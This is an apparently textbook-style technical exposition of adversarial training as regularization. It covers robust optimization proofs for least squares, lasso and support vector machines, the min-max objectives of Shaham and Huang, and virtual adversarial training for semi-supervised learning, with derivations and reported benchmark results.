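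Other recent methods pursue the aim of a gradient penalty by different means. *DeepDefense* (2025) aligns the gradient with the input at each layer, so that perturbations at right angles to the input have no first-order effect. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) rejects explicit penalties as too computationally demanding and relies on the tendency of ordinary training to limit curvature.

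*Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) replaces the search for the worst perturbation with a penalty on a few sensitive directions, recomputed at every step. On inputs with 784 dimensions, seven such directions accounted for about two-thirds of the adversarial effect, while seven random ones accounted for almost none. The method takes less computation than adversarial training with three gradient steps per example, but it still works well only when perturbations are small. For large perturbations, training on actual adversarial examples was substantially better.

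## Adversarial training as robust optimization

The penalty formulas only approximate the effect of training a model on its worst-case inputs, and the approximation gets worse as the perturbations grow. Robust optimization describes this training exactly, because it minimizes the loss on the worst-case data. By 2008, researchers in this field had proved that some popular regularizers are equivalent to guarding against worst-case data. In November 2015, two groups applied robust optimization to neural networks, one mainly to explain the lower test error and the other mainly to make networks resistant to altered inputs.

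### Uncertainty sets

Ordinary optimization takes its data as given. Suppose a factory manager uses a table of costs and capacities to choose the cheapest production plan. If one machine is slightly slower than listed, the plan may be impossible. In robust optimization, the manager first defines an *uncertainty set* of all the versions of the table that the plan must work for, then picks the plan with the lowest worst-case cost. The set needs no probabilities, but it must have limits because no plan works for every conceivable table.

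In machine learning, the training data correspond to the table and the model's parameters to the plan. *Theory and Applications of Robust Optimization* (2010), a survey, describes several cases in which a regularized model is also the robust solution of a problem with no regularizer. These include support vector machines and least squares with a penalty on the weights.

### A proof for least squares

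Linear regression predicts a number $y_i$ from an input $x_i$ by computing $w^\top x_i$. Let the matrix $X$ have one row for each example and one column for each feature, so that $Xw - y$ is the list of prediction errors. Now suppose that the recorded inputs are slightly wrong and the true matrix is $X + D$, where all we know about $D$ is that its Frobenius norm is at most $\gamma$. Then for every $w$,

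$$\max_{\lVert D\rVert_F \le \gamma} \lVert (X+D)w - y\rVert_2 = \lVert Xw-y\rVert_2 + \gamma \lVert w\rVert_2$$

To prove this, we first show that no $D$ can make the left-hand side exceed the right-hand side. By the triangle inequality, the left-hand side is at most $\lVert Xw-y\rVert_2 + \lVert Dw\rVert_2$. Each entry of $Dw$ is the dot product of a row of $D$ with $w$, so its absolute value is at most the length of that row times $\lVert w\rVert_2$. Squaring these bounds, adding them up and taking the square root gives $\lVert Dw\rVert_2 \le \lVert D\rVert_F \lVert w\rVert_2 \le \gamma\lVert w\rVert_2$.

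Next we need a $D$ that does exactly this much damage. If $w = 0$, both sides equal $\lVert y\rVert_2$ and there is nothing to prove. Otherwise, let $u$ be the error vector $Xw-y$ divided by its length (or any vector of length one, if all the errors are zero), and choose

$$D^* = \gamma\, \frac{u\, w^\top}{\lVert w\rVert_2}$$

This matrix has Frobenius norm $\gamma$, and $D^*w = \gamma\lVert w\rVert_2\, u$. This perturbation lengthens the error vector by $\gamma\lVert w\rVert_2$ without changing its direction, which gives the right-hand side exactly.

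For example, suppose two examples have errors 0.3 and 0.4, with weights $(0.6, 0.8)$ and $\gamma = 0.1$. The error vector has length 0.5 and the weight vector has length 1, so the worst case is $0.5 + 0.1 \times 1 = 0.6$. To reach it, $D^*$ moves the first example by 0.06 and the second, which the model already fits worse, by 0.08. The errors become 0.36 and 0.48.

The shape of the uncertainty set determines the penalty. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robust Regression and Lasso*, gave each column of $D$ its own limit, as if a separate instrument with a known accuracy had measured each feature. If column $j$ has length at most $c_j$, almost the same proof turns the worst case into

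$$\lVert Xw - y\rVert_2 + \sum_j c_j\,\lvert w_j\rvert$$

When the limits are equal, this is the *lasso*, least squares with an $L_1$ penalty. Xu and colleagues used robustness to explain why this penalty sets many weights to exactly zero. A feature keeps a nonzero weight only if it remains relevant under every allowed disturbance. If a disturbance of length $c_j$ can make column $j$ uncorrelated with the remaining errors, the robust solution gives that feature zero weight. The result appears in textbooks such as *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026).

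These equivalences assume that the targets $y$ are known exactly and that the loss is the length of the error vector, not its square as in ordinary least squares. Xu and colleagues note that the two losses give the same solutions once the penalty's coefficient is adjusted. *Characterization of the equivalence of robustification and regularization* (2014) extends the result to a general family of norms and notes that handling the squared loss directly requires more complicated uncertainty sets.

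### Support vector machines and a shared budget

A support vector machine for two classes uses the hinge loss, $\max(1-m, 0)$, where $m$ is the score margin. The loss is zero for examples that are right by a comfortable margin and rises in a straight line for the rest. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, let an adversary move the training examples, with a limit $c$ on the total distance moved. If no linear classifier separates the two classes perfectly, then

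$$\max_{\sum_i \lVert r_i\rVert_2 \le c}\; \sum_i \max\bigl(1 - y_i(w^\top (x_i + r_i) + b),\, 0\bigr) = c\,\lVert w\rVert_2 + \sum_i \max(1-m_i, 0)$$

The right-hand side is the usual regularized support vector machine, up to the choice of coefficient. Because the classes overlap, at least one example is on the wrong side, where the hinge loss is already rising. The adversary can raise that example's loss by $c\lVert w\rVert_2$ by using the whole budget to move it. Splitting the budget among several examples cannot raise the total loss by more, because no example's loss can rise faster than $\lVert w\rVert_2$ per unit of distance.

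Earlier robust classifiers limited each example's movement separately. Xu and colleagues thought this much too pessimistic because it lets every example move as far as possible at the same time. With $N$ examples, the smallest set with separate limits that contains theirs allows a total movement of $Nc$, and the penalty can be $N$ times as large. They used this to explain why regularized support vector machines often did better than the earlier robust classifiers on data with neutral noise.

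Adversarial training also gives each example its own perturbation budget, so it is closer to the approach they criticized than to the one in their theorem. The worst-case hinge loss is then $\sum_i \max(1 - m_i + \varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_2, 0)$. The extra term has no effect on examples classified correctly by a wide enough margin, so the penalty fades as it does in logistic regression. The classical theorems therefore make it plausible that training on worst-case data regularizes a model, but they don't cover adversarial training itself.

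### One step up and one step down

Shaham, Yamada and Negahban (2015), in *Understanding Adversarial Training*, proposed the robust version of neural network training. Each training example gets an uncertainty set $\mathcal{U}_i$, usually a ball around it in some norm, and the network minimizes

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_{\tilde{x}_i \in\, \mathcal{U}_i} J(\theta, \tilde{x}_i, y_i)$$

In this *min-max objective*, the parameters minimize the loss at the worst allowed perturbation of each example. Finding that perturbation exactly is intractable in general, and fully solving even an approximate version at every update would be impractical. Shaham and colleagues therefore replaced each half of the problem with a single step. For every example in a batch, the program holds the parameters fixed and takes one ascent step, moving the input to the point in $\mathcal{U}_i$ where a linear approximation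 of the loss is highest. Then it holds the altered inputs fixed and takes one descent step on the parameters, using only those inputs and not the original examples.

The norm of the ball determines the ascent step, as in the calculation by Lyu and colleagues. With the max norm, the step is the fast gradient sign step, so the method becomes the one Nøkland had published a month earlier. With the $L_1$ norm, the step changes a single pixel, and Shaham and colleagues found MNIST digits that a convolutional network misclassified after such a change. They also showed that if the uncertainty set contains only the directions in which real data vary, the objective leads to a penalty like that of the manifold tangent classifier.

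They used a convolutional network with two convolutional and two fully connected layers for MNIST, and a version of the much deeper VGG network for CIFAR-10. They also tested the retrained networks on 1,203 altered digits and 1,712 altered photographs that the ordinarily trained networks had misclassified.

| Training | MNIST, clean | MNIST, altered | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
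| Ordinary | 99.09% | 0% | 90.79% | 0% |
| $L_1$ ball | 99.16% | 33.83% | 91.11% | 56.31% |
| $L_2$ ball | 99.28% | 76.55% | 91.04% | 59.92% |
| $L_\infty$ ball | **99.33%** | **79.96%** | **91.36%** | **65.01%** |

Clean accuracy rose in all six comparisons. On MNIST, the baseline made 91 mistakes and the three adversarially trained networks made 84, 72 and 67. On CIFAR-10, training with the max-norm ball gave 57 fewer mistakes than the baseline's 921. The six results are not independent, because the three networks for each dataset are compared with the same baseline. If that baseline came from an unlucky run, all three would look good. The paper reports no repeated runs and does not state the size of the balls used in training.

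The CIFAR-10 baseline was also weaker than it needed to be. Shaham and colleagues took the network from a public web post and turned off the code that flips half the images in each batch. The post's title gives the original network's accuracy as 92.45%. Flipping images may therefore have helped more than adversarial training did, and it takes almost no computation. Nobody tested whether adversarial training would have improved the network further with flipping left on.

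### The gradient at the worst perturbation

Huang and colleagues published the same min-max objective that month, but they wanted a classifier that resists perturbations. They regarded the earlier objectives of Goodfellow and Nøkland as heuristics, with no analysis showing that the resulting networks would be robust. They moved their own analysis of regularization to an appendix.

They also justified treating the perturbation as a constant when computing the parameter gradient, which had looked like a shortcut. Write $L(\theta)$ for the loss at the worst perturbation, and let $r^*$ be the worst perturbation for the current parameters $\theta_0$. Huang and colleagues proved that, almost everywhere,

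$$\nabla_\theta L(\theta_0) = \nabla_\theta J(\theta_0, x + r^*, y)$$

where the gradient on the right holds $r^*$ fixed. To see why, compare $L(\theta)$ with the loss at the fixed perturbation $r^*$ as $\theta$ varies. The fixed-perturbation loss can never be higher than $L$, which is the loss at the worst perturbation for each $\theta$, and the two are equal at $\theta_0$. Two smooth curves that touch without crossing must have the same slope where they touch. So if the program really has found the worst perturbation, ignoring its dependence on the parameters introduces no error.

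This is a version of Danskin's theorem, a standard result about min-max problems. Sabelli (2026), in *Homogenization of $\ell_2$-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions*, explains when it fails. If two perturbations both maximize the loss but give different gradients, the worst-case loss has a kink and no gradient at that point. This happens in linear regression when the model fits an example exactly, because raising the prediction then increases the loss as much as lowering it.

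Huang and colleagues trained with an $L_2$ gradient step. For testing they also used a stronger attack, which estimates the smallest perturbation that would make each wrong class score higher than the right one, then moves towards the class that needs the smallest. With ten classes this takes about ten times as much computation, so they did not train on it. The table shows accuracy on clean images and under the stronger attack, with perturbations of $L_2$ size 1.5 on MNIST and 0.5 on CIFAR-10. The last two columns use batch normalization, which standardizes the signals inside the network for each batch.

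| Training | MNIST, clean | MNIST, attacked | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked | CIFAR-10 with batch norm., clean | CIFAR-10 with batch norm., attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 99.22% | 48.93% | **88.1%** | 46.6% | **89.5%** | 68.7% |
| Dropout and Goodfellow's objective | **99.37%** | 90.35% | 85.6% | 73.4% | 88.6% | 75.4% |
| Dropout and Huang's objective | 99.34% | **96.27%** | 86.4% | **75.0%** | 89.0% | **75.9%** |

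Both kinds of adversarial training greatly increased resistance to the attack. On clean MNIST digits they removed about a dozen of 78 mistakes, but on clean CIFAR-10 photographs they did worse than dropout alone. Huang's objective was worse by 1.7 points without batch normalization and by half a point with it. Shaham and colleagues reported a gain on the same dataset from nearly the same method, so the min-max objective alone does not determine whether clean accuracy rises or falls. The two groups used different networks and perturbation steps, and either difference could explain the disagreement.

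The appendix compares the objective with weight decay for logistic regression. When a linear classifier can separate the two classes, ordinary logistic regression has no finite solution, because scaling up the weights of a separating classifier always lowers the loss. Weight decay always prevents this, but training on perturbed examples is guaranteed to do so only if the gap between the classes is narrower than twice the perturbation size, so that the perturbed classes overlap. Huang and colleagues therefore called training on perturbed examples the weaker form of regularization. They also showed that the loss it adds is not a convex function of the weights, because it can rise and then fall as the weights grow. For a single training example with $x = 1$, $y = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the added loss is zero at $w = 0$, about 0.19 at $w = 2$ and below 0.01 at $w = 10$.

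### From worst-case loss to clean test error

Every uncertainty set contains the original example, so the worst-case loss on a training example is never lower than its clean loss. Reducing the worst-case loss therefore limits the clean loss on the training set. However, test error depends on new examples, which the min-max objective does not include.

We can predict fewer mistakes on clean test data only if we assume something about where the test examples lie. If a test digit falls inside the uncertainty set of a training digit with the same label, its loss can't exceed that training digit's worst-case loss, which training has made small. Shaham and colleagues stated this assumption explicitly, and expected a regularizing effect if many test points are close to training points of the same class.

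Xu and colleagues had used the same idea to prove a theorem about support vector machines. They paired each test example with a training example of the same class within a distance $c$, using each training example only once. As both sets grow, the share of test examples that can be paired approaches 100%, however small $c$ is. The regularizer accounts for the difference within each pair, and the effect of the unpaired examples shrinks to zero. This gave them a new proof that the error of support vector machines converges to the best possible, without the usual arguments about the classifier's complexity.

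The theorem applies in the limit of unlimited data, and MNIST is far too small to approximate that limit. The proof divides the space of possible inputs into small cubes and requires enough examples to fill them evenly. For 784 pixels and $c = 1$, each cube has sides of 1/28, so there are $28^{784}$ cubes for each label, which is more than $10^{1100}$. Images of handwritten digits occupy very few of these cubes, but the proof does not use this fact.

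The assumption that test images lie inside the balls around training images is probably false for max-norm balls. MNIST images are nearly pure black and white, so shifting a pen stroke by one pixel changes some pixels by almost the full range, and few test digits are likely to be within 0.25 of any training digit at every pixel. If so, the worst-case guarantee covers hardly any of the test set, and the lower clean error must come from how the network behaves outside the balls. Wider margins might produce that behaviour, but robust optimization does not guarantee it.

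Later theory has mostly concerned the worst-case loss itself. Tu, Zhang and Tao (2018), in *Theoretical Analysis of Adversarial Learning*, bounded a model's expected worst-case loss on new examples. They observed that it equals the ordinary expected loss on a shifted distribution, in which every example is moved to its worst allowed position. Such a bound also puts an upper limit on clean error. But a model that misclassifies 10% of examples at their worst positions could have a clean error anywhere from zero to 10%, so reducing worst-case error does not necessarily reduce clean error.

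### What a single ascent step misses

Training with one ascent step does not minimize the true worst-case loss. The step finds the worst point only if the loss is close to linear throughout the ball. Suppose the loss at a training example rises gently to the right, reaching 0.2 at the edge of the ball. To the left, it dips and then climbs to 2 because a hidden unit switches on. The gradient points right, so the step finds the 0.2 and misses the 2. In general, the loss after one step is a lower bound on the worst-case loss and may be far below it, so reducing it can leave the worst case as bad as before. The gradient argument of Huang and colleagues requires the true worst perturbation, so it does not apply exactly here.

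In their own results, a fully connected MNIST network trained on Goodfellow's objective classified 93.9% of digits correctly after a sign step, but only 83.6% after the nearest-class attack with the same $L_2$ size. Attacks that take many small steps, which became common after 2016, exposed this weakness more clearly. It matters more for security than for regularization, because an attacker can search for a point that training missed, while ordinary test digits are not chosen to exploit the weakness.

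### When linear models match ridge or lasso

For linear regression the worst perturbation has an exact formula, so researchers could later work out which regularizer adversarial training resembles. Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, started from

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \bigl(\lvert e_i\rvert + \varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_*\bigr)^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i e_i^2 + 2\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_* \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \lvert e_i\rvert + \varepsilon^2\lVert w\rVert_*^2$$

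where $e_i = y_i - w^\top x_i$ is the error on example $i$ and $\lVert w\rVert_*$ is the dual norm of the weights. In terms of the data matrix, adversarial training limits each row of the disturbance, while the lasso result of Xu and colleagues limits each column. The middle term on the right is what distinguishes it from an ordinary penalty, because the pressure on the weights depends on how large the errors are.

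That dependence disappears when all the targets are positive, every feature averages zero, and the weights are small enough that no prediction exceeds its target. Then every $\lvert e_i\rvert$ equals $e_i$ and the predictions average zero, so the average error equals the average target whatever the weights are, and the penalty depends only on $\lVert w\rVert_*$. Max-norm training then has the same solution as the lasso for some value of its coefficient, and $L_2$ training has the same solution as ridge regression, which is least squares with weight decay. Ribeiro and colleagues found a similar but approximate match for inputs distributed symmetrically around zero. On a dataset of 442 diabetes patients with ten features, the weights from max-norm training and the lasso were almost indistinguishable.

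With more features than examples, small perturbations have a different effect. In the simplest case, there is one example with $y = 1$ and an input of length one, and the weights are $a$ times that input. For non-negative $a$, adversarial training with $L_2$ perturbations of size up to $\varepsilon$ minimizes $(\lvert 1 - a\rvert + \varepsilon a)^2$. The minimum is at $a = 1$, a perfect fit, for any $\varepsilon$ below 1, and it jumps to $a = 0$ for any $\varepsilon$ above 1. The jump comes from the kink in the absolute value at zero error. Ridge regression with coefficient $\lambda$ instead gives $a = 1/(1+\lambda)$, which shrinks smoothly as $\lambda$ grows. With more data there is still a threshold for $\varepsilon$, below which adversarial training fits all the training targets exactly, including any noise in them, with the smallest weights that can do so. Ridge regression and the lasso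 approach that solution only as their penalties vanish.

Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro (2026), in *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training*, connected the shared and separate budgets. They let the perturbation size vary between examples and limited a norm of the list of sizes. If the limit is on the root mean square, the worst case gives the same penalty as a shared budget. For $L_2$ perturbations this is the case proved above, and for max-norm perturbations it gives the lasso with an unsquared error. If the limit is on the largest size, the result is adversarial training. They proved that, for the whole family, the error in recovering the true relationship at the training inputs shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{n}$, or $1/n$ if few features matter and the features are not too strongly correlated. The rates are the same for shared and separate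 budgets, which suggests that separate budgets are less wasteful than Xu and colleagues had feared, at least in linear regression. But these are upper bounds, so the actual errors could differ.

Sabelli studied how training reaches its solution for $L_2$ perturbations and a stream of Gaussian inputs. Up to constant factors, the loss evolves as it would in ordinary least squares with a learning rate and a ridge penalty that both change during training. The formula above shows why. If the errors are Gaussian with root mean square $s$, their average size is about $0.8s$. The gradient of the expected loss is then the least-squares gradient multiplied by $1 + 0.8\,\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_2/s$, plus the gradient of a ridge penalty with coefficient $\varepsilon^2 + 0.8\,\varepsilon s/\lVert w\rVert_2$. The penalty is strong while the errors are large compared with the weights and weakens as the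 fit improves. If training converges, the final weights solve an ordinary ridge problem.

Choosing a lasso coefficient with a guarantee requires knowing how noisy the targets are, because noisier data need a larger penalty. In adversarial training the penalty grows with the errors automatically, and Ribeiro and colleagues proved a comparable guarantee for a perturbation size that does not depend on the noise. In *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features* (2025), Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues extended this to kernel methods, which fit curved functions by applying a linear model to transformed inputs. Finding the worst change to the original inputs is generally intractable for these methods, so they perturbed the transformed inputs, which gives an exact formula similar to that of kernel ridge regression. With a default perturbation size, the method often did about as well as kernel ridge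 regression tuned by cross-validation.

The perturbation size in these models has to shrink roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ as the training set size $n$ grows for good results on clean data. A defender cannot shrink it this way, because the size of an attack does not depend on how much training data the defender has. With enough data, the best perturbation size for clean accuracy will therefore be smaller than the one needed for security.

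## Virtual adversarial training: smoothing predictions without labels

The fast gradient sign step and the min-max objective both depend on the loss $J(\theta, x, y)$, which requires the correct label $y$. This is a serious limitation because people can often collect a million images easily but label only a few thousand. *Semi-supervised learning* means training on a few labelled examples together with many unlabelled ones. *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training* (Miyato, Maeda and colleagues, July 2015) extended adversarial perturbations to this setting. The method looks for the small perturbation that most changes the network's prediction, whether or not that prediction is right, and trains the network to change its prediction less in response.

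### Replacing the label with a prediction

Suppose a network gives two classes the probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 for an input $x$, and 0.6 and 0.4 for the perturbed input $x + r$. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart two such distributions are:

$$\mathrm{KL}[p \,\Vert\, q] = \sum_k p_k \log \frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

Here it is $0.9 \log 1.5 + 0.1 \log 0.25$, or about 0.23. It is zero when the distributions are the same and positive otherwise. Write $D$ for the divergence between the network's predictions at $x$ and at $x + r$:

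$$D(r, x, \theta) = \mathrm{KL}\bigl[\,p(\cdot \mid x, \theta) \,\Vert\, p(\cdot \mid x + r, \theta)\,\bigr]$$

The *virtual adversarial perturbation* is the one that makes $D$ largest within a limit on its $L_2$ size:

$$r_v = \arg\max_{\lVert r \rVert_2 \le \varepsilon} D(r, x, \theta)$$

Miyato and his co-authors defined the *local distributional smoothness* of the network at $x$ as $-D(r_v, x, \theta)$. Its highest possible value is zero, which means that no allowed perturbation changes the prediction at all. Virtual adversarial training (VAT) rewards smoothness at every input, labelled or not. With $N_l$ labelled examples and $N$ examples in total, it minimizes

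$$\frac{1}{N_l} \sum_{\text{labelled}} J(\theta, x, y) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{N} \sum_{\text{all}} D(r_v, x, \theta)$$

*Virtual Adversarial Training* (Miyato, Maeda and colleagues, 2017), a later and longer paper, explains the name. Ordinary adversarial training compares the prediction at the perturbed input with a target that gives the correct label a probability of one. VAT instead uses the network's current prediction as the target, treating it as a "virtual" label.

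A virtual label can be wrong. If the network confidently classifies a 4 as a 9, the VAT penalty encourages it to classify slightly altered copies of the digit as 9s too. A network that gave the same prediction for every input would have a penalty of zero. Only the loss on the labelled examples prevents these outcomes, so VAT still needs some labels.

### Finding the worst direction

The fast gradient sign method uses a linear approximation of the loss, but that doesn't work for $D$. At $r = 0$ the two predictions are identical and $D$ is zero, its lowest possible value, so its gradient with respect to $r$ is zero as well. The first term that distinguishes one direction from another is the second-order term:

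$$D(r, x, \theta) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, r^\top H r$$

$H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $D$ with respect to $r$ at $r = 0$. An *eigenvector* of $H$ is a direction that $H$ stretches without turning, and its *eigenvalue* is the factor by which $H$ stretches it. For a fixed length $\varepsilon$, $r^\top H r$ is largest when $r$ points along the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, $\mu_1$. The divergence in that direction is about $\tfrac{1}{2}\varepsilon^2 \mu_1$.

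Computing the eigenvectors exactly is far too slow to repeat for every example at every update, because the time needed grows with the cube of the number of pixels. Miyato and his co-authors instead used power iteration, which starts with a random direction $d$ of length one, multiplies it by $H$, scales the result back to length one, and repeats.

For example, if $H$ has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and the starting direction is $d = (0.6, 0.8)$, then $d^\top H d = 4 \times 0.36 + 0.64 = 2.08$. Multiplying $d$ by $H$ gives $(2.4, 0.8)$, which becomes about $(0.95, 0.32)$ after rescaling to unit length. This raises $d^\top H d$ to about $4 \times 0.9 + 0.1 = 3.7$, against a maximum of 4, and another iteration would raise it to about 3.98. Each multiplication stretches the part of $d$ along the top eigenvector the most, so $d$ approaches that eigenvector's direction unless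 that part was exactly zero at the start.

The program never has to build $H$. The product $Hd$ is the rate at which the gradient of $D$ changes as $r$ moves along $d$, so a finite difference can estimate it from the gradients at $r = 0$ and at $r = \xi d$, where $\xi$ is a tiny number such as $10^{-6}$. The gradient at $r = 0$ is zero, which leaves only one to compute:

$$Hd \approx \frac{1}{\xi}\, \nabla_r D(r, x, \theta)\Big|_{r = \xi d}$$

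Scaling to length one removes the factor $1/\xi$. With a single iteration, the whole search reduces to

$$r_v \approx \varepsilon\, \frac{g}{\lVert g \rVert_2}, \qquad g = \nabla_r D(r, x, \theta)\Big|_{r = \xi d}$$

This is the $L_2$ gradient step of Lyu and colleagues, with the network's own prediction in place of the label and the input moved very slightly so that the gradient is not zero. One training update then goes as follows:

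1. The program runs the clean inputs through the network and stores the predictions as fixed numbers.
2. It moves each input by $\xi$ in a random direction and computes the gradient $g$ of the divergence with respect to the pixels.
3. It scales $g$ to length $\varepsilon$, which gives $r_v$.
4. It runs $x + r_v$ through the network and computes the gradient of the divergence with respect to the parameters.
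5. It multiplies this gradient by $\lambda$, adds the ordinary gradient from the labelled examples, and updates the parameters.

The penalty takes two forward and two backward passes, plus another forward pass for the clean prediction if the input has no label. A full update takes three backward passes, one more than adversarial training.

Training treats the perturbation as a constant, as in earlier methods. When Miyato and his co-authors tried to account for its dependence on the parameters, the extra term was so volatile that the method no longer regularized well. They also held the clean prediction fixed, so that training moves the prediction at $x + r_v$ towards the one at $x$. This improved generalization further.

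More than one power iteration hardly helped. On CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels, Miyato and colleagues measured test errors of 14.18%, 14.19% and 14.25% with one, two and four iterations. They concluded that the largest eigenvalue must be far above the next one, and warned that this might not hold for every dataset. A property of $H$ probably helps too. If $p_k$ is the probability of class $k$, then

$$H = \sum_k \frac{1}{p_k}\, \nabla_x p_k \,(\nabla_x p_k)^\top$$

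The probabilities always add up to one, so their gradients add up to zero, and with ten classes $H$ has at most nine nonzero eigenvalues. A random direction among 784 pixels has on average about 1% of its squared length in the nine dimensions spanned by the corresponding eigenvectors, and one multiplication by $H$ removes the rest. With two classes there is only one such dimension, so a single iteration finds it.

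### What the penalty does in linear models

For linear regression, the VAT penalty has an exact formula. If the model predicts a normal distribution with mean $w^\top x$ and variance $\sigma^2$, a perturbation changes the prediction by $(w^\top r)^2 / 2\sigma^2$. The worst perturbation points along $w$, and the penalty is

$$\frac{\varepsilon^2}{2\sigma^2}\, \lVert w \rVert_2^2$$

This penalty is the same as weight decay when the program stores the weights directly. If it stored their cube roots instead, weight decay would shrink the cube roots, while VAT would still penalize the weights themselves. VAT acts on the function that a network computes, so different parameters that give the same function receive the same penalty. Miyato and colleagues considered this an important advantage.

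In logistic regression, where $P$ is the probability of the correct label, the penalty is approximately

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, P(1-P)\, \varepsilon^2 \lVert w \rVert_2^2$$

The table compares it with adversarial training for the weights used earlier, $(2, -1, 0.5)$, and perturbations of $L_2$ size 0.1.

| Score margin | Rise in loss, adversarial training | VAT penalty |
|---|---|---|
| −3 (confidently wrong) | 0.219 | 0.0012 |
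| 1 | 0.067 | 0.0052 |
| 5 (confidently right) | 0.0017 | 0.0002 |

Virtual adversarial training (VAT) acts mainly on examples the model is uncertain about. Unlike adversarial training, it has little effect on confident mistakes, because without labels it can't distinguish them from confident correct answers.

The VAT penalty is also smaller in every row because it grows with $\varepsilon^2$ instead of $\varepsilon$. For small perturbations its strength depends only on the product $\lambda\varepsilon^2$, so tuning both has little benefit. Miyato and his co-authors set $\lambda$ to 1 in their benchmark experiments and tuned only $\varepsilon$.

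### Results with all the labels

The first test used two artificial problems, each with only 16 training points. The points lay on two interlocking half-moons in one problem and two circles in the other, and were mapped linearly from the plane into 100 dimensions. Over 50 repetitions, VAT and adversarial training had much lower test errors than weight decay, dropout or random perturbations. In the examples Miyato and his co-authors plotted, only these two methods produced the intended boundary in both problems. Dropout failed on the moons, and random perturbations failed on the circles.

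For permutation-invariant MNIST, they trained networks with batch normalization and up to four hidden layers. They chose the settings for each method on 10,000 validation digits, retrained on all 60,000, and averaged the test errors of ten runs. The random perturbations in this table have a fixed length and a random direction, but the objective is otherwise the same as for VAT.

| Training | Clean test error |
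|---|---|
| Plain network | 1.11% |
| Random perturbations | 0.843% |
| Adversarial training, $L_\infty$ | 0.788% |
| Adversarial training, $L_2$ | 0.708% |
| **VAT** | **0.637%** |

Only the ladder network had a lower published error on this task, 0.57%. Standard deviations across runs were 0.03 to 0.06 percentage points, so random starting weights are unlikely to explain the methods' ranking. Still, VAT misclassified only seven fewer digits than $L_2$ adversarial training, on a single test set.

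Miyato and his co-authors also tested training with random perturbations on clean digits, a comparison that Goodfellow and colleagues had left out. Random perturbations removed 27 of the plain network's 111 mistakes, while max-norm adversarial training removed 32 and VAT removed 47. Much of the gain therefore did not require a worst-case direction. The random perturbations had to be longer, though. Miyato and his co-authors searched lengths from 5 to 15 for them, and from 1 to 3 for VAT.

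They later checked whether random perturbations did worse only because their gradients were noisier. On MNIST this noise was up to three times as large as with VAT, so they averaged the gradients from nine random perturbations at every update, which should cut the noise to a third. VAT still did better, so its advantage seems to come mostly from smoothing the network in its most sensitive direction.

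On CIFAR-10 with all 50,000 labels, a convolutional network with dropout had an error of 6.67%. Random perturbations reduced it to 6.30% and VAT to 5.81%, averaged over three runs. The training images included shifted and mirrored copies, which Shaham and colleagues had left out when they tested adversarial training, so VAT reduced the error beyond what this augmentation achieved. Using a better network reduced it more than VAT did, since a 190-layer DenseNet had already reached 3.46% without VAT.

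### Results with few labels

Two other methods from this period smoothed a network's predictions on unlabelled data. The pseudo-ensemble method, which Philip Bachman and colleagues introduced in 2014, randomly perturbs the input and hidden layers, as dropout does, and penalizes the resulting variation in the layers' outputs. The ladder network, which Antti Rasmus and colleagues published the same month as VAT, adds noise to every layer and learns to reconstruct each layer's clean signal from its noisy signal and the layer above. It needs extra components for the reconstruction, whereas VAT only adds a term to the loss.

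Miyato and colleagues compared VAT with published results on permutation-invariant MNIST, using 100 or 1,000 labelled digits and treating nearly all the others as unlabelled:

| Method | 100 labels | 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain network, labelled digits only | 21.98% | 7.25% |
| Pseudo-ensembles | 10.79% | 2.23% |
| Pseudo-ensembles with pretraining | 5.21% | 2.64% |
| Deep generative model | 3.33% | 2.40% |
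| VAT | 2.33% | 1.36% |
| Ladder network | **1.06%** | **0.84%** |

With 100 labels, VAT removed almost nine-tenths of the plain network's mistakes. This is a far larger effect than any method had with all the labels, and it can't be due to chance.

The gains on harder images were also large. With 1,000 labels on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, VAT had an error of 24.63%, compared with 43.21% for a plain network and 36.02% for the best earlier method. On NORB, photographs of objects in five categories, the corresponding errors were 9.88%, 20.00% and 18.79%. These networks were also permutation-invariant, which explains the high error rates on SVHN.

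The number of labels is somewhat misleading, because Miyato and his co-authors chose $\varepsilon$ using another 1,000 labelled images, ten times the size of the labelled training set in the 100-label experiment. Anyone with 1,100 labelled digits would train on most of them. The best value of $\varepsilon$ also changed with the number of labels. The researchers searched between 0.2 and 0.4 with 100 labels and between 1.5 and 2.5 with more, so a person without validation labels could easily have picked a bad value.

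The 2017 paper reduced the 100-label error to 1.36%, using a deeper network with noise added to its hidden layers. Training with random perturbations gave an error of 6.81% in the same experiment. The direction of the perturbation therefore mattered much more with 100 labels than with 60,000. By then, some methods that also learned to generate digits had errors below 1%.

### Adding entropy minimization

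VAT asks for predictions that stay the same near each input, but they need not be confident. A network that gives two classes 0.5 each throughout a region has no penalty there. To discourage this, Miyato and colleagues added the average *entropy* of the predictions to the objective:

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\sum_k p_k(x) \log p_k(x)$$

Entropy measures how uncertain a prediction is. It is 0.69 for probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, 0.33 for 0.9 and 0.1, and zero for complete certainty. Yves Grandvalet and Yoshua Bengio proposed minimizing it on unlabelled data in 2004. A model trained only to minimize entropy could do so with predictions that jump sharply between nearby points, which VAT penalizes.

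Miyato and his co-authors tested the combination with convolutional networks, using 1,000 labels on SVHN and 4,000 on CIFAR-10. The augmentation in the last three rows consists of small shifts and, on CIFAR-10, mirror images.

| Method | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Random perturbations, small network | 8.41% | 18.56% |
| VAT, small network | 6.83% | 14.87% |
| VAT, large network | 5.77% | 14.18% |
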